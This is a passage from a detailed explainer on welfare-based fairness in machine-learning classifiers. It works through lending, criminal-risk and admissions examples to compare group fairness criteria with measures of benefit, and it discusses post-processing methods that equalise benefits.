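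Correcting the scores does not fix the index, which is now lowest when the bank lends to nobody. The welfare function W does better. With the corrected scores and γ = 0.8, it is 1.10 for the present rule, 1.00 for refusing everyone and 0.65 for approving everyone. With the scores from the COMPAS experiment, approving everyone would have come first. The ranking still depends heavily on the aversion to risk, since at γ = 0.4 refusing everyone scores slightly higher than the present rule, at 1.00 against 0.97.

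The constant 1 in D - Y + 1 can also affect which rule has the lower index. It keeps scores from being negative, but Jin and colleagues allow other values, with c for a correct decision and c + a or c - a for an error. If c is 10 and a is 1, the present rule has a lower index than approving everyone.

Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the right scores depend on the context. One could also defend their scores as a measure of whether people get what they deserve, but then the index would no longer measure benefit, and someone would have to decide what people deserve.

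### Who decides what people deserve?

Kasy and Abebe object that "merit" in this field usually means whatever serves the decision maker's aim. An employer who could predict productivity perfectly and hired only for profit would satisfy predictive parity by definition, however unequal the result. Speicher and colleagues' index is likewise 0, meaning no unfairness, for any perfect classifier. If everyone in group A would repay a loan and nobody in group B would, such a classifier would lend only to group A.

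To show what group averages can hide, Kasy and Abebe estimated how long COMPAS defendants would spend in jail under three sets of risk scores. The first uses the actual scores. The second lowers them by one point for Black defendants and raises them by one point for white defendants. The third gives the highest score to everyone who reoffended and the lowest to everyone else.

| Scores | Reoffended among high-risk, Black / white | Mean days in jail, Black / white | Range of the middle half of all defendants, in days |
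|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49 / 37 | 24 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53 / 29 | 25 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 66 / 43 | 60 |

Predictive parity improves at each step, while jail time becomes more unequal overall. Kasy and Abebe say that inequality between the racial groups also grows at each step, but in their figures the gap grows only at the first step, from 12 to 23.5 days, and is 23 days with perfect prediction. The estimates assume that scores are as good as randomly assigned among defendants with similar records. The last scenario uses only the two most extreme scores, which in itself makes jail time more unequal.

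Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, illustrates the objection with the example of a company that promotes whoever will add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. This is unbiased by the usual definitions. Kasy would instead ask how the promotions affect people's welfare across and within groups. The objection is weaker in lending, where repayment matters to the borrower as well as the bank.

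Kasy and Abebe also propose measuring whose interests a system serves by finding how much weight each person's gain would need for the system's decisions to maximise welfare. A decision maker should approve someone if weight × gain exceeds the cost of approval. Suppose each loan costs a bank 1. If the bank lends to a person who gains 2, that person's weight must be above 0.5. If it refuses a person who would gain 10, that person's weight must be below 0.1. The bank acts as if the first person's gains mattered at least five times as much, which Kasy and Abebe interpret as a sign of social power.

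This calculation assumes that every approval costs the same. If the second loan would have cost the bank 6 because default was likely, the refusal implies only that the second person's weight was below 0.6. A weight of 0.55 for both people would then explain both decisions, with no evidence that the bank favoured either.

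## Do the standard criteria make disadvantaged groups better off?

Demographic parity and equal opportunity only compare rates across groups, so a bank can satisfy them in ways that leave the disadvantaged group worse off. Yet people usually defend these criteria as protection for disadvantaged groups. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) studies who gains and loses as a decision maker enforces such a criterion more strictly.

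### The weights behind a classifier

Hu and Chen treat favourable decisions as a good that a social planner hands out from a limited supply. The planner maximises the sum of w_i × u_i, where u_i is person i's utility and w_i is the weight society gives it. Ordinary training only minimises prediction errors and uses no such weights, but Hu and Chen prove that for any set of decisions a classifier makes, there are weights that would lead the planner to the same decisions.

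If the good is divisible, these weights follow from the fact that, at the planner's optimum, moving a little of the good from one person to another cannot raise the weighted total. This means w_i × m_i must be the same for everyone, where m_i is what person i would gain from slightly more of the good, so each weight equals k / m_i for some constant k. For example, if an extra dollar is worth 0.5 to one person and 0.1 to another, a planner who considers the division optimal must give the second person's gains five times the weight.

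We can infer less from yes-or-no decisions, which only put limits on the weights, as in Kasy and Abebe's method. Hu and Chen keep the formula and let m_i be the difference between getting a favourable decision and not getting one. But that difference doesn't depend on what the classifier decides, so the weights don't either. Every approval then adds exactly k to the total, so the planner would be just as content with any other decisions that approved the same number of people.

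### How a stricter constraint can cost both groups approvals

Hu and Chen's main result concerns the support vector machine, a classifier that gives each person a score f and approves those with a positive score. Training penalises scores that are on the wrong side of zero, or on the right side by less than 1. The fairness constraint, which comes from Zafar and colleagues, limits the covariance between a person's score and their group z, which is 0 or 1:

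|(1 / n) × Σ (z_i - z̄) × f_i| ≤ ε

Here z̄ is the average of z, and a smaller ε makes the constraint stricter. Hu and Chen prove that always preferring the smaller ε violates the Pareto principle, which rules out choosing an option that is worse for someone and better for nobody. Some reductions in ε increase the training loss without changing anyone's decision, and others take a favourable decision away from someone without giving one to anyone else. Hu and Chen also claim that both groups can lose, but in their proof one group loses at each step while the other's decisions stay the same.

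An invented example shows that both groups can indeed lose. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and the bank knows only whether an applicant owns a home. Sixty people in A and 30 in B do. Of the homeowners 80% would repay, compared with 20% of the others. Leaving out the term that normally keeps a support vector machine's weights small, training gives these results:

| ε | Homeowners' score | Others' score | Approved in A | Approved in B | Training loss |
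|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.00 | -1.00 | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 0.33 | -1.00 | 60 | 30 | 116 |
| 0.05 | -0.33 | -1.00 | 0 | 0 | 152 |
| 0 | -1.00 | -1.00 | 0 | 0 | 188 |

A strict constraint stops the classifier from using home ownership, because more people in A own homes. Without that information, the classifier cannot tell applicants apart. Since only 47% of them would repay, it refuses everyone, which is a pure case of levelling down.

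The example also shows a weakness of the covariance constraint. Reducing ε from 0.15 to 0.10 makes the classifier fairer by this measure, but the approval rates still differ by 30 percentage points. Decision makers use the covariance because it is much easier to optimise than the approval rates. Part of Hu and Chen's result therefore comes from using this substitute, although they argue that the result extends to other constraints with a similar mathematical form.

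In a test on the Adult dataset, a collection of census records used to predict who has a high income, the constraint affected the classifier only when ε was below about 0.175. In that range, the numbers of men and women with a positive prediction went up and down as ε decreased, and some stricter settings (lower ε) left the groups worse off than looser ones.

The exact curves are doubtful, because the published algorithm counts some correctly classified people as errors. It treats anyone whose training penalty has the maximum weight as misclassified, even if their score is on the right side of zero but too close to it. In the example at ε = 0.10, it would count homeowners who would repay as having been refused, although their score of 0.33 gets them a loan.

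Hu and Chen also count every favourable decision as a benefit, whatever happens afterwards. In the example, refusing everyone prevents 72 repaid loans but also 18 defaults. In the income data, it isn't obvious that a person benefits when a classifier predicts that they have a high income.

### When more loans lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, do include what happens after the decision. They measure a group's benefit by the change in its average credit score. In their simulation, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, while a refusal changes nothing. An applicant who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of:

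75 × p - 150 × (1 - p) = 225 × p - 150

This is positive if p is above two thirds. But if the bank loses four times as much from a default as it earns from a repaid loan, it profits only when p is above 0.8.

Suppose that group B consists of five equal parts with different repayment probabilities, and that the bank always lends to the safest applicants first:

| Share of B approved | p of the last fifth approved | Expected change for that fifth | Change in B's average score |
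|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 0.7 | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | -15.0 | +9.0 |
| 80% | 0.4 | -60.0 | -3.0 |
| 100% | 0.2 | -105.0 | -24.0 |

Plotting the last column against the first gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. It rises while the bank is adding borrowers who can expect to gain, then falls. In this example, the group improves at any approval rate below 75%, stagnates at 75% and declines above it. A bank that only wants profit would approve 20% and raise the average by 10.5 points. At rates between 50% and 75%, the group still improves, but by less than it would at 20%. Liu and colleagues call this relative harm.

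Now add a group A in which 80% of applicants have a p of 0.9 and the rest 0.6. The bank would like to approve 80% of A and 20% of B, but demographic parity requires one rate for both. The most profitable common rate depends on how large group B is:

| B's share of all applicants | Common approval rate | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | -3.0 |
| 25% | 60% | +9.0 |
| 40% | 40% | +12.0 |

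The criterion hurts group B when the group is small, because B's defaults then cost the bank too little to outweigh the profit from group A. Equal opportunity does less damage in this case. When B makes up 10% of applicants, the bank approves 80% of A, including 86% of those who would repay. To reach the same share of B's repayers, it approves 70% of B. B's average score then rises by 3.0 points, compared with the 10.5 points it would gain with no fairness rule.

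Liu and colleagues prove that both criteria can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither is always better for the disadvantaged group. Maximising profit never causes a decline if the bank is more cautious than the borrowers' interests require. Equal opportunity can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. This happens when the profit-maximising bank already approves a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's, because a few people in the disadvantaged group are very safe borrowers and most of the rest are very risky.

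They also ran the model on 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times its profit from a repaid loan, demographic parity led it to approve so many Black applicants that their average score fell. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on their scores as maximising profit, and neither caused a decline. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was more cautious and none of the three policies lowered the average score of Black applicants.

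The scores and repayment rates are real, but the 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions. A credit score is also only one part of a person's welfare, so a loan that paid for urgent medical treatment may have left the borrower better off even if they defaulted. The model covers only one round of lending.

### What happens in the next round

Researchers have since developed methods that account for delayed effects. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents a training algorithm that lets the user cap the probability of producing a classifier with an unfair long-term impact. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) relates delayed impact to performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the population they are about.

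*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the lending model to a second round, in which applicants return with their new scores. Suppose an applicant repays with probability 0.8, and the bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default. The expected profit on the first loan is 0. If repaying raises the applicant's repayment probability to 0.9, a second loan has an expected profit of 0.9 × 1 - 0.1 × 4 = 0.5. If the applicant defaults instead, the bank refuses the second loan and loses nothing more. Making the first loan therefore adds 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the bank's expected future profit.

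A bank that sets its cutoffs using only past data misses this gain. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that if such a gain exists for disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point, the bank should not give fairness a weight close to zero. Some larger weight will be better for the bank, for fairness or for both, and worse for neither. This holds if the bank judges fairness by how the worse-off group does. If the bank instead tries to close the gap between groups, it may also refuse more advantaged applicants, and the result holds only if the gain outweighs that loss. In experiments with credit scores of Black and white Americans, small fairness weights were inferior in this way for a bank that counted costs only on the loans it made.

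The result is compatible with the outcome curve, on which a small increase in lending helps group B and a large one harms it. But it is a weaker argument for fairness than it seems. The future profit comes from any applicant near the break-even point, so a bank that looked ahead would lend more to both groups even if it cared only about profit. The fairness measures also count only refusals as harm, so they include a default only if it leads to a later refusal.

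Valdrighi and colleagues point out that a decision maker can even gain when the people it decides about become worse off. Suppose a bank cares only about accuracy and lends to someone with a p of 0.5. If repaying raises p to 0.6 and defaulting lowers it to 0.2, the person's average p falls to 0.4. But the bank's chance of misjudging them in the next round falls from 0.5 to 0.3, because their behaviour is easier to predict. Three quarters of this improvement comes from the case where they default.

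### When people respond to the classifier

In the models above, people don't choose whether to repay. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) studies people who consider how a classifier will judge them before they act. In most earlier work of this kind, people could change only how they looked to the classifier, for example by manipulating their application. In this paper, they can change the outcome Y itself, for example by complying with a regulation.

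Equalised odds and predictive parity conflict because base rates differ between groups. A decision maker can avoid the conflict by first randomising some decisions to equalise the groups' error rates, then adjusting the size of the reward or penalty attached to a decision until the same share of each group complies. The base rates are then equal, so both criteria hold.

A simple version shows the price. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate 0.2, so complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision by 0.6. People comply if this is worth more to them than the effort, which varies evenly between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0 and 2 in group B. The stakes can be a reward for a favourable decision or a fine for an unfavourable one:

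| | Share complying | Average benefit with a reward | Average benefit with a fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, stakes of 1 | 60% | 0.38 | -0.62 |
| Group B, stakes of 1 | 30% | 0.29 | -0.71 |
| Group B, stakes of 2 | 60% | 0.76 | -1.24 |

Doubling the stakes for group B gives both groups the same confusion matrix. If the stakes are a reward, group B ends up much better off. If they are a fine, group B, for which compliance is harder, pays twice as much for the same decision and ends up much worse off. The standard criteria give the same result in both cases. Penn and Patty therefore treat equal stakes as a separate requirement and show that it is sometimes, but not always, compatible with the others.

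Other work on strategic behaviour also gives reasons for caution. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) notes that a fairness constraint can affect each group's behaviour differently, and that rejecting people who have genuinely improved discourages effort. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) cites research by Xie and Zhang in which disparities could persist even though the decision maker enforced fairness at every model update.

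### Small differences in rates and large differences in benefit

Classifiers rarely meet a criterion exactly, so auditors may accept any difference below some small ε. Fadina and Schmidt criticize this practice in *The Unfairness of ε-Fairness*, which first appeared in 2024. They prove that a tiny difference in probabilities can come with an enormous benefit gap, but the proof works only if the benefit values can be enormous too.

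Their college example supports a different point, because it satisfies demographic parity exactly. The college admits 80% of applicants from each group, but 90% of admitted students finish a degree in one group and 70% in the other. The share of all applicants who finish therefore differs by 16 percentage points, which is not a small ε.

Admitting everyone in the second group would close the gap only if the college also admitted fewer people from the first. Fadina and Schmidt consider a college with 1,000 places, 1,000 applicants from the first group and 250 from the second. It could equalise benefits by admitting 97.3% of the second group and 75.7% of the first. If completion rates stayed the same, about 851 students would graduate, compared with 860 under equal admission rates. But this works only if dropping out costs nothing. If each dropout were left with a debt of 60,000, admitting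 everyone in the second group would still leave a gap of 9,250 per applicant. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the college has to improve completion rates.

In the paper's mortgage example, the average approved borrower in the group with more defaults is 105,000 better off than if the lender had refused them. The lender would therefore close the gap by approving about 86% of that group instead of 80%, provided the additional borrowers were as likely to repay as those already approved. The paper concludes instead that the lender should approve fewer people in that group.

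### The case for the standard criteria

The standard criteria require no assumptions about what a decision is worth, so a lender can't escape a bad result by proposing different benefit values. An auditor can check demographic parity with only a record of decisions and group membership, and predictive parity once the approved loans have come due. Equal opportunity is harder to audit because it also depends on the unknown outcomes of rejected applicants. Penn and Patty see the appeal of such "context-free" benchmarks, though they think the trade-offs between criteria require a closer look at consequences.

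This practical defence is a good answer to the claim that a tiny ε can hide an enormous benefit gap. If an analyst can produce a gap of any size by choosing suitable values, the gap may reflect those choices more than the classifier. But the defence doesn't answer the college example, where the difference in completion rates is in the records. The only value judgement needed to see a problem there is that finishing a degree is better than dropping out.

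Liu and colleagues add that the criteria look better if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. If the probability of repayment for everyone in group B were 0.1 higher than the bank believes, approving 80% of the group would raise its average score by 15.0 points instead of lowering it by 3.0. Demographic parity would then raise the group's average score as much as maximising profit would.

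They also propose choosing the approval rate that raises the disadvantaged group's scores the most, within a limit on lost profit. Unlike demographic parity, this method relies on an accurate model of how loans affect people, but an imperfect model may be good enough. With the same mistaken estimates, the method would approve 40% of group B and raise the group's average score by 21.0, if the profit limit allowed it.

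A classifier designed for another goal sometimes meets a standard fairness criterion as a result. Penn and Patty describe a result by Jung and colleagues about a decision maker who wants as many people as possible to comply with a rule. If the evidence about each person is equally informative in both groups, the classifier that maximizes compliance has equal error rates across the groups.

A more fundamental defence is that people have a right to equal treatment, whatever its consequences. If a bank refuses a qualified applicant because of her group, she has a complaint even if the loan would have done her no good. Equal error rates reflect the similar idea that people who behave alike should have the same chance of a favourable decision. Hu and Chen also accept that a sum of utilities leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. If equal treatment is a right, falling credit scores are no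 objection to a criterion, because it is not meant to raise them. A bank that refuses an applicant for her own good also takes away her choice, since she could have turned down a loan that she thought would harm her.

However, the standard criteria express such a right imperfectly, because they compare group averages, and satisfying them often requires treating similar individuals differently. In the lending example with a small group B, demographic parity leads the bank to approve people in B who have a 40% chance of repaying and refuse people in A who have a 60% chance. The people refused in A could also appeal to equal treatment.

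The appeal to rights also doesn't support the claim that demographic parity will make a disadvantaged group better off. That claim is a prediction about consequences, and in the credit simulation it was wrong for the less cautious bank. If tightening a covariance constraint changes no decisions, nobody is treated more equally, so the appeal to rights doesn't justify that either. If a stricter constraint leads the bank to refuse everyone, a defender of rights can accept the loss, but has to explain what right the refusals protect.

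Unequal stakes are an even harder problem for this defence. If two groups have the same error rates but one pays double the fine, few people would call that equal treatment. A defender could reply that the right covers the consequences of a decision as well as the decision, but then an auditor would have to measure those consequences.

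## How can a classifier be adjusted to equalise benefits?

A bank that finds a benefit gap between two groups can train a new classifier, or it can keep the old one and change some of its decisions. Changing the decisions, known as post-processing, is quicker and works even if the bank bought the classifier and cannot retrain it. Hardt and colleagues used post-processing to equalise error rates, and Pichler and colleagues use it to equalise benefits.

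### Four approval probabilities

One method starts with a happiness function, a benefit function that may use any feature. A classifier is "ε-fair" if the two groups' average happiness differs by at most ε. The method finds the most accurate ε-fair way to change the classifier's decisions. The rule for changing a decision uses only the original decision and the person's group.

With two groups and two possible decisions, the rule consists of four probabilities, each of which is an applicant's chance of getting the loan in the end:

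| | Classifier approves | Classifier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | a1 | a0 |
| Group B | b1 | b0 |

Leaving the classifier alone means setting a1 and b1 to 1 and a0 and b0 to 0.

In the second version of the bank example, where group B has fewer repayers, the classifier approves 50 people in group A, of whom 40 would repay. If the bank confirms each approval with probability a1, it makes the right decision about 40 × a1 + 10 × (1 - a1) of them on average. Adding up the same calculation for all four cells gives the number of correct decisions among the 200 applicants:

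125 + 30 × a1 - 30 × a0 + 5 × b1 - 55 × b0

If a repaid loan is worth 1, a default -1 and a refusal 0, the average benefits are:

- Group A: 0.30 × a1 - 0.30 × a0
- Group B: 0.05 × b1 - 0.55 × b0

The bank maximises the number of correct decisions while keeping the two averages within ε of each other and every probability between 0 and 1. Each unknown in these expressions is multiplied only by a fixed number, so the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

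The program stays linear however complicated the happiness function is. Suppose the value of a loan depends on its size, its duration and the borrower's savings. The rule treats everyone in a cell alike, so the program uses only what the average happiness of the people in that cell would be with a loan and without one. The bank calculates these averages before it solves the program, so they enter as fixed numbers.

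Solving the program for three values of ε gives:

| ε | a1 | Correct decisions | Average benefit, A | Average benefit, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 80% | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 72.5% | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 67.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The other three probabilities don't change. To equalise benefits completely, the bank refuses five sixths of the people it would have approved in group A, and nobody in group B gains. This is levelling down, but the program has no better solution. Most of the people the classifier refused in group B would default, so approving some of them at random would do that group more harm than good.

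The linear program scores this solution the same as one in which the bank confirms all of group A's approvals and also lends to five sixths of the people in group A whom the classifier refused. Most of these extra borrowers would default, which lowers the group's average to 0.05 with the same loss of accuracy. The two solutions tie because nothing in the program measures the total benefit of the loans.

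### Closing a funding gap

The first of the paper's three studies uses invented loan applications. An applicant qualifies if a base amount, about 500,000 on average, is no more than ten times their salary, which is true of half the applicants. One third of the applicants, here called group B, then request 50,000 more than the base amount without affecting their chances. Happiness is the amount lent, or 0 after a refusal. (Measured as a share of what people requested, funding was equal from the start.)

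The classifier is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it was right about 83.3% of new applicants. (The paper elsewhere gives this figure as approximately 82%.) A rough solution needs only two assumptions, that the classifier approves half of each group and that it is equally accurate for every kind of applicant. The funding gap is then 25,000, and the bank can close it from either side:

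| | Reject some of B's approvals | Approve some of A's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those decisions changed | 9.1% | 10% |
| Share of all applicants affected | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Accuracy lost, in percentage points | 1.0 | 2.2 |

The last row follows from the classifier's accuracy. Of every six decisions that the bank reverses at random, about five were right and one was wrong, so the six reversals leave about four fewer correct decisions.

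The linear program selects the first option because it reduces accuracy less. The estimated loss of one percentage point is close to the published result, in which closing the gap reduced accuracy by less than one point.

By this calculation the bank lends less to group B and no more to group A, so the program levels down again. The main reason is that group B is smaller. If group B made up two thirds of the applicants instead of one third, changing decisions about group B would reduce accuracy more than changing decisions about group A, so the program would approve more people in group A. A group's relative size should not determine whether it gains or loses loans, but it does if accuracy is the only aim besides equalising benefits.

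None of the standard criteria narrowed the gap much. Equalised odds widened it slightly and reduced accuracy by almost four points, to 79.5%. This loss may mean that the forest predicted less well for the smaller group. Post-processing can't improve those predictions, so it has to make the other group's worse.

The starting accuracy of 83.3% is lower than it needs to be because the method draws each decision at random, using the forest's estimated probability. An applicant with an estimated 90% chance of qualifying is therefore refused one time in ten. If the estimate is right, decisions for such applicants are correct 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), whereas approving everyone whose chance is above one half would be correct for 90% of them. The small loss of accuracy from the fairness adjustment is thus measured against a classifier that has already lost some accuracy through random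 decisions.

### Working hours and returns on loans

The second study uses the Adult census records. The classifier predicts whether a person has an income above $50,000, and happiness is:

100 × D - hours worked per week

where D is 1 for a prediction of high income. The idea is that people are happier if they earn well without working long hours. Pichler and colleagues report that their method had the best trade-off between accuracy and equal happiness, but that demographic parity did about as well. Under demographic parity, the happiness gap was negligible at one level of accuracy and larger on either side of it.

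The formula explains this pattern. A group's average happiness is 100 times its share of high-income predictions, minus its average working hours. The classifier can't change anyone's hours, so they shift each group's average by a fixed amount. Suppose group A works six hours a week more than group B. Equal happiness then requires group A's share of high-income predictions to be six percentage points higher than group B's, while demographic parity requires the shares to be equal. If group A's share starts out 20 points higher, gradually tightening demographic parity equalises happiness when the difference reaches six points, then opens a new gap in group B's favour.

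The happiness function thus amounts to demographic parity with a different target, and the target depends on the arbitrary factor of 100. With a factor of 20, group A would need 30 points more high-income predictions to make up for the same six hours. It is also hard to see why a prediction should make up for long hours, since someone wrongly labelled a high earner counts as happy but is not paid any more.

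The third study is closer to a real lending decision. It uses a dataset called Financial Risk for Loan Approval, and the happiness from an approved loan is:

loan amount × (R - interest rate × duration)

The interest rate runs from 4% for applicants with the best credit scores to 18% for those with the worst. R, the assumed return on the loan, depends mainly on the loan's purpose. It ranges from 0.02 for a car to 0.12 for education, with small additions for having an advanced degree, having a job and having held that job for more than five years.

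This formula makes most long loans look harmful because it charges interest for the whole duration but counts the return only once, and R cannot exceed 0.16. If duration is measured in years, even the ideal borrower, who has a doctorate and pays 4%, only breaks even on a four-year loan. An employed borrower with a credit score of 720, no advanced degree and a long-held job might borrow 10,000 for education over five years. Her return is 1,400 and her interest is 3,000, so the loan counts as a loss of 1,600. If the return came every year, she would gain 4,000. Where most approvals have negative values, the group with more loans is less happy, and the bank could make both groups equally happy by refusing everyone.

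The data are synthetic too. *Financial Loan DataScience Notebook* (jovicdev97, 2024), a public analysis of the dataset, describes it as generated data with 20,000 records. Kaggle's *Financial Risk V2*, apparently a copy, has a similar description. Pichler and colleagues say all three of their datasets have 48,842 records, which is the size of Adult. They do not name the two groups they compare in this study. Of the three studies, only the one about working hours uses records of real people.

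In the loan-risk study, the method was the most accurate way to reach the smallest gap on the validation data, which was used to calculate the four probabilities. On the test data, which was not used in the calculation, no method closed the gap completely, but this one was still the most accurate at gaps near zero. Some difference between the two sets of results is expected because averages vary from sample to sample.

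According to the paper's bound for the standard criteria, 10,596 people from each group are enough to estimate every number in the program to within 0.02 with 99% probability. The paper says its experiments meet this condition, but the validation data contain only about 7,800 people across both groups, or 16% of the records. The bound covers the worst case, so a smaller sample may be enough in practice, as it seems to have been for the invented loans.

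### What the rule cannot see

The rule that changes decisions does not use the loan amount, although the happiness function does. In the funding example, the bank rejects 9.1% of group B's approvals at random. Suppose half of group B's approved loans were for 100,000 and half for 1,000,000. The average would still be 550,000, so a random rule would still have to reject 9.1% of them. A rule that rejected only the larger loans would need to reject just 5% of group B's approvals.

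The rule also ignores how confident the classifier was. Rejecting an applicant who has a 55% chance of qualifying reduces the number of correct decisions by only 0.1 on average, compared with two thirds for an applicant chosen at random from those approved. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a post-processing method, LinearPost, that uses this information. It takes the estimated probability of each combination of group and outcome for every person, and solves a linear program to decide how much weight to give each one. It is designed to meet the standard fairness criteria rather than to equalise benefits.

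An earlier proposal by Ramnarayan uses a feature, income, in both the measure and the rule. It weights each wrongful refusal by the value of a loan to someone with that income, and equalises the weighted total across groups. The rule has a separate approval probability for each combination of group, income class and original decision. With two groups and five income classes, this makes 20 unknowns instead of 4, but the problem is still a linear program. A bank that has to reduce the harm to group B can therefore give the additional loans to that group's poorest qualified applicants, who need them most. Using finer income classes makes the measure of harm more precise but requires more data, because each class contains fewer people. Ramnarayan did not test how much the method reduces accuracy.

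The happiness function has a close precedent. Six years before Pichler and colleagues' paper appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference, Hossain and colleagues had defined the same tolerance on the difference between two groups' average utilities, and their utilities could also depend on any feature. Pichler and colleagues add a simple way to adjust an existing classifier for any such function.

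Hossain and colleagues also prove that if a classifier with two possible decisions is built and adjusted without any information about utilities, the only way to guarantee equal average utility is to decide every case by a fair coin toss. The linear program avoids this limit because it includes each group's average happiness, even though the final rule doesn't use anyone's loan amount. The rule therefore depends on those averages being accurate. If group B later starts asking for smaller loans, the bank will go on rejecting 9.1% of its approvals until someone recalculates the rule.

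A linear program can also use every feature the decision maker has. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, consider a public defender's office in California that offers clients free rides to court, since missing a court date can lead to arrest. For each type of client, the program chooses the probability of offering a ride. It maximises:

value of the outcomes - Σ λ × |average spending on the group - average spending on everyone|

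The sum runs over the groups, the weight λ sets how much each gap matters, and total spending must stay within a budget. Because an absolute value is not linear, the standard method is to add an unknown w for each group, require it to be at least as large as the gap in either direction, and subtract λ × w instead. A larger w lowers the total, so the best solution makes w equal to the size of the gap.

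In a simulation based on the office's records, a policy designed only to get as many people as possible to court spent an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client. Vietnamese clients tended to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. With a penalty for the spending gap, the program can move money to Vietnamese clients and still give rides to those for whom a ride makes the most difference. A rule based only on the group and the original decision would have to choose among them at random. Unlike a fixed tolerance, the penalty also lets the office accept a gap that would be too expensive to close.

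Using more features requires the decision maker to know more. The office must estimate how much a ride would help each type of client, and unless the types have something in common, the data it needs grow with the number of types. The method of Pichler and colleagues has an advantage for a bank with few records, because with two groups, two decisions and one happiness score it needs only 16 estimates, however many features the happiness function uses.

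Both approaches may treat two otherwise identical people differently because of their group. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that optimising for parity across protected groups is illegal in some contexts in the United States.

### Training a classifier for benefits

Post-processing can only change the decisions of an already trained classifier. In the bank example, no choice of the four probabilities could raise group B's average benefit above 0.05, because the classifier didn't distinguish the group's repayers from its defaulters well enough. A classifier trained to take benefits into account might do better, if the data contain the information needed to tell them apart.

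Hossain and colleagues add a penalty to training, so that the classifier minimises its loss plus a weight λ times the sum of the benefit gaps. This is difficult to optimise directly because decisions are yes-or-no, so a small change to the classifier usually changes no decisions but occasionally flips one. They therefore replace the loss and the utilities with smoother functions. The final classifier is a random mixture of several simpler ones, trained one after another.

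The method was tested in simulated advertising, where each person sees one of five adverts and the advertiser's interests differ from the viewer's. With four groups, the penalty reduced the benefit gaps by at least about 30% compared with ordinary training, but increased the advertiser's loss. Another classifier, trained to maximise viewers' total utility, also did very well on fairness, but it too increased the advertiser's loss considerably. Maximising total utility also evened out benefits here because everyone can be shown their favourite advert, whereas a limited fund can't give a loan to everyone who wants one.

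Training a classifier for benefits requires knowing what those benefits are, but Rosenfeld and Xu pointed out that people who want accurate predictions have a reason to exaggerate what these are worth to them. To address this, *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) proposes holding an auction before training, with payments designed to make honesty worthwhile, and then training the classifier that maximises total benefit. Later users pay nothing. Because the method maximises the total, it may leave a large gap between groups.

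### Training on the quality of the final decision

Predictions often feed into a separate decision, as when a hospital predicts how much each patient would benefit from care and then divides a budget. Some prediction errors don't affect the division, while others change who gets help. Wang and Chen (2026), in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, therefore train the predictor on three things at once:

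- the average prediction error
- the difference in prediction error between groups
- the regret, which is how much fairer the allocation would have been if the true benefits had been known

They calculate how a small change in the predictor would affect each of the three, and combine the results to decide how to adjust the predictor. This works because the hospital can give each patient slightly more or less care. The method does not apply directly to loan decisions, which are either 0 (refuse) or 1 (approve).

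One experiment used records of 48,784 patients, 11.4% of them Black, with benefits constructed from patients' chronic conditions and avoidable medical costs. The table compares a simple linear predictor with a larger neural network. Regret is relative to the best attainable score, and lower numbers are better throughout:

| Trained on | Regret, linear | Regret, network | Error disparity, linear | Error disparity, network |
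|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.193 | 0.139 | 29.5 | 21.2 |
| Regret only | 0.229 | 0.129 | 101.3 | 71.0 |
| All three | 0.131 | 0.130 | 34.1 | 25.3 |

Training on regret alone made the errors much more unequal between Black and other patients, and with the linear predictor it did not even reduce regret. Training on all three aims together reduced regret by about a third with the linear predictor, but by only 6% with the network. When a predictor is already good, the more complicated training has little to improve. In a second experiment, with simulated data and a similar network, regret differed less between ordinary training and the new methods than it did between repeated runs.

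These results are less informative about fairness between groups than the paper's title suggests. The paper's measure of a fair allocation depends on a parameter, α. At α = 0 only the total benefit counts, and as α grows the measure approaches maximin. The results in the table use α = 2. Wang and Chen show that at this value the measure gives the same score as one that ignores groups, so the lower regret reflects a fairer distribution among individual patients. At the other two values they tested, 0.5 and 1.5, group membership does affect the allocation, but the advantage in regret disappeared when the network was used. For a hospital that already predicts benefits well, the experiments give little reason to expect that this kind of training would distribute care more fairly between groups than ordinary training followed by a fair division of the budget.

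## What does fairness in benefits cost the decision maker?

A bank cares about accuracy only because it affects profit, and a hospital only because it affects patients and budgets. Wilms and Heitz therefore measure how much of its own utility a decision maker loses by equalizing benefits, rather than how much accuracy it loses, which was the main measure in the previous section.

### Two aims and a frontier

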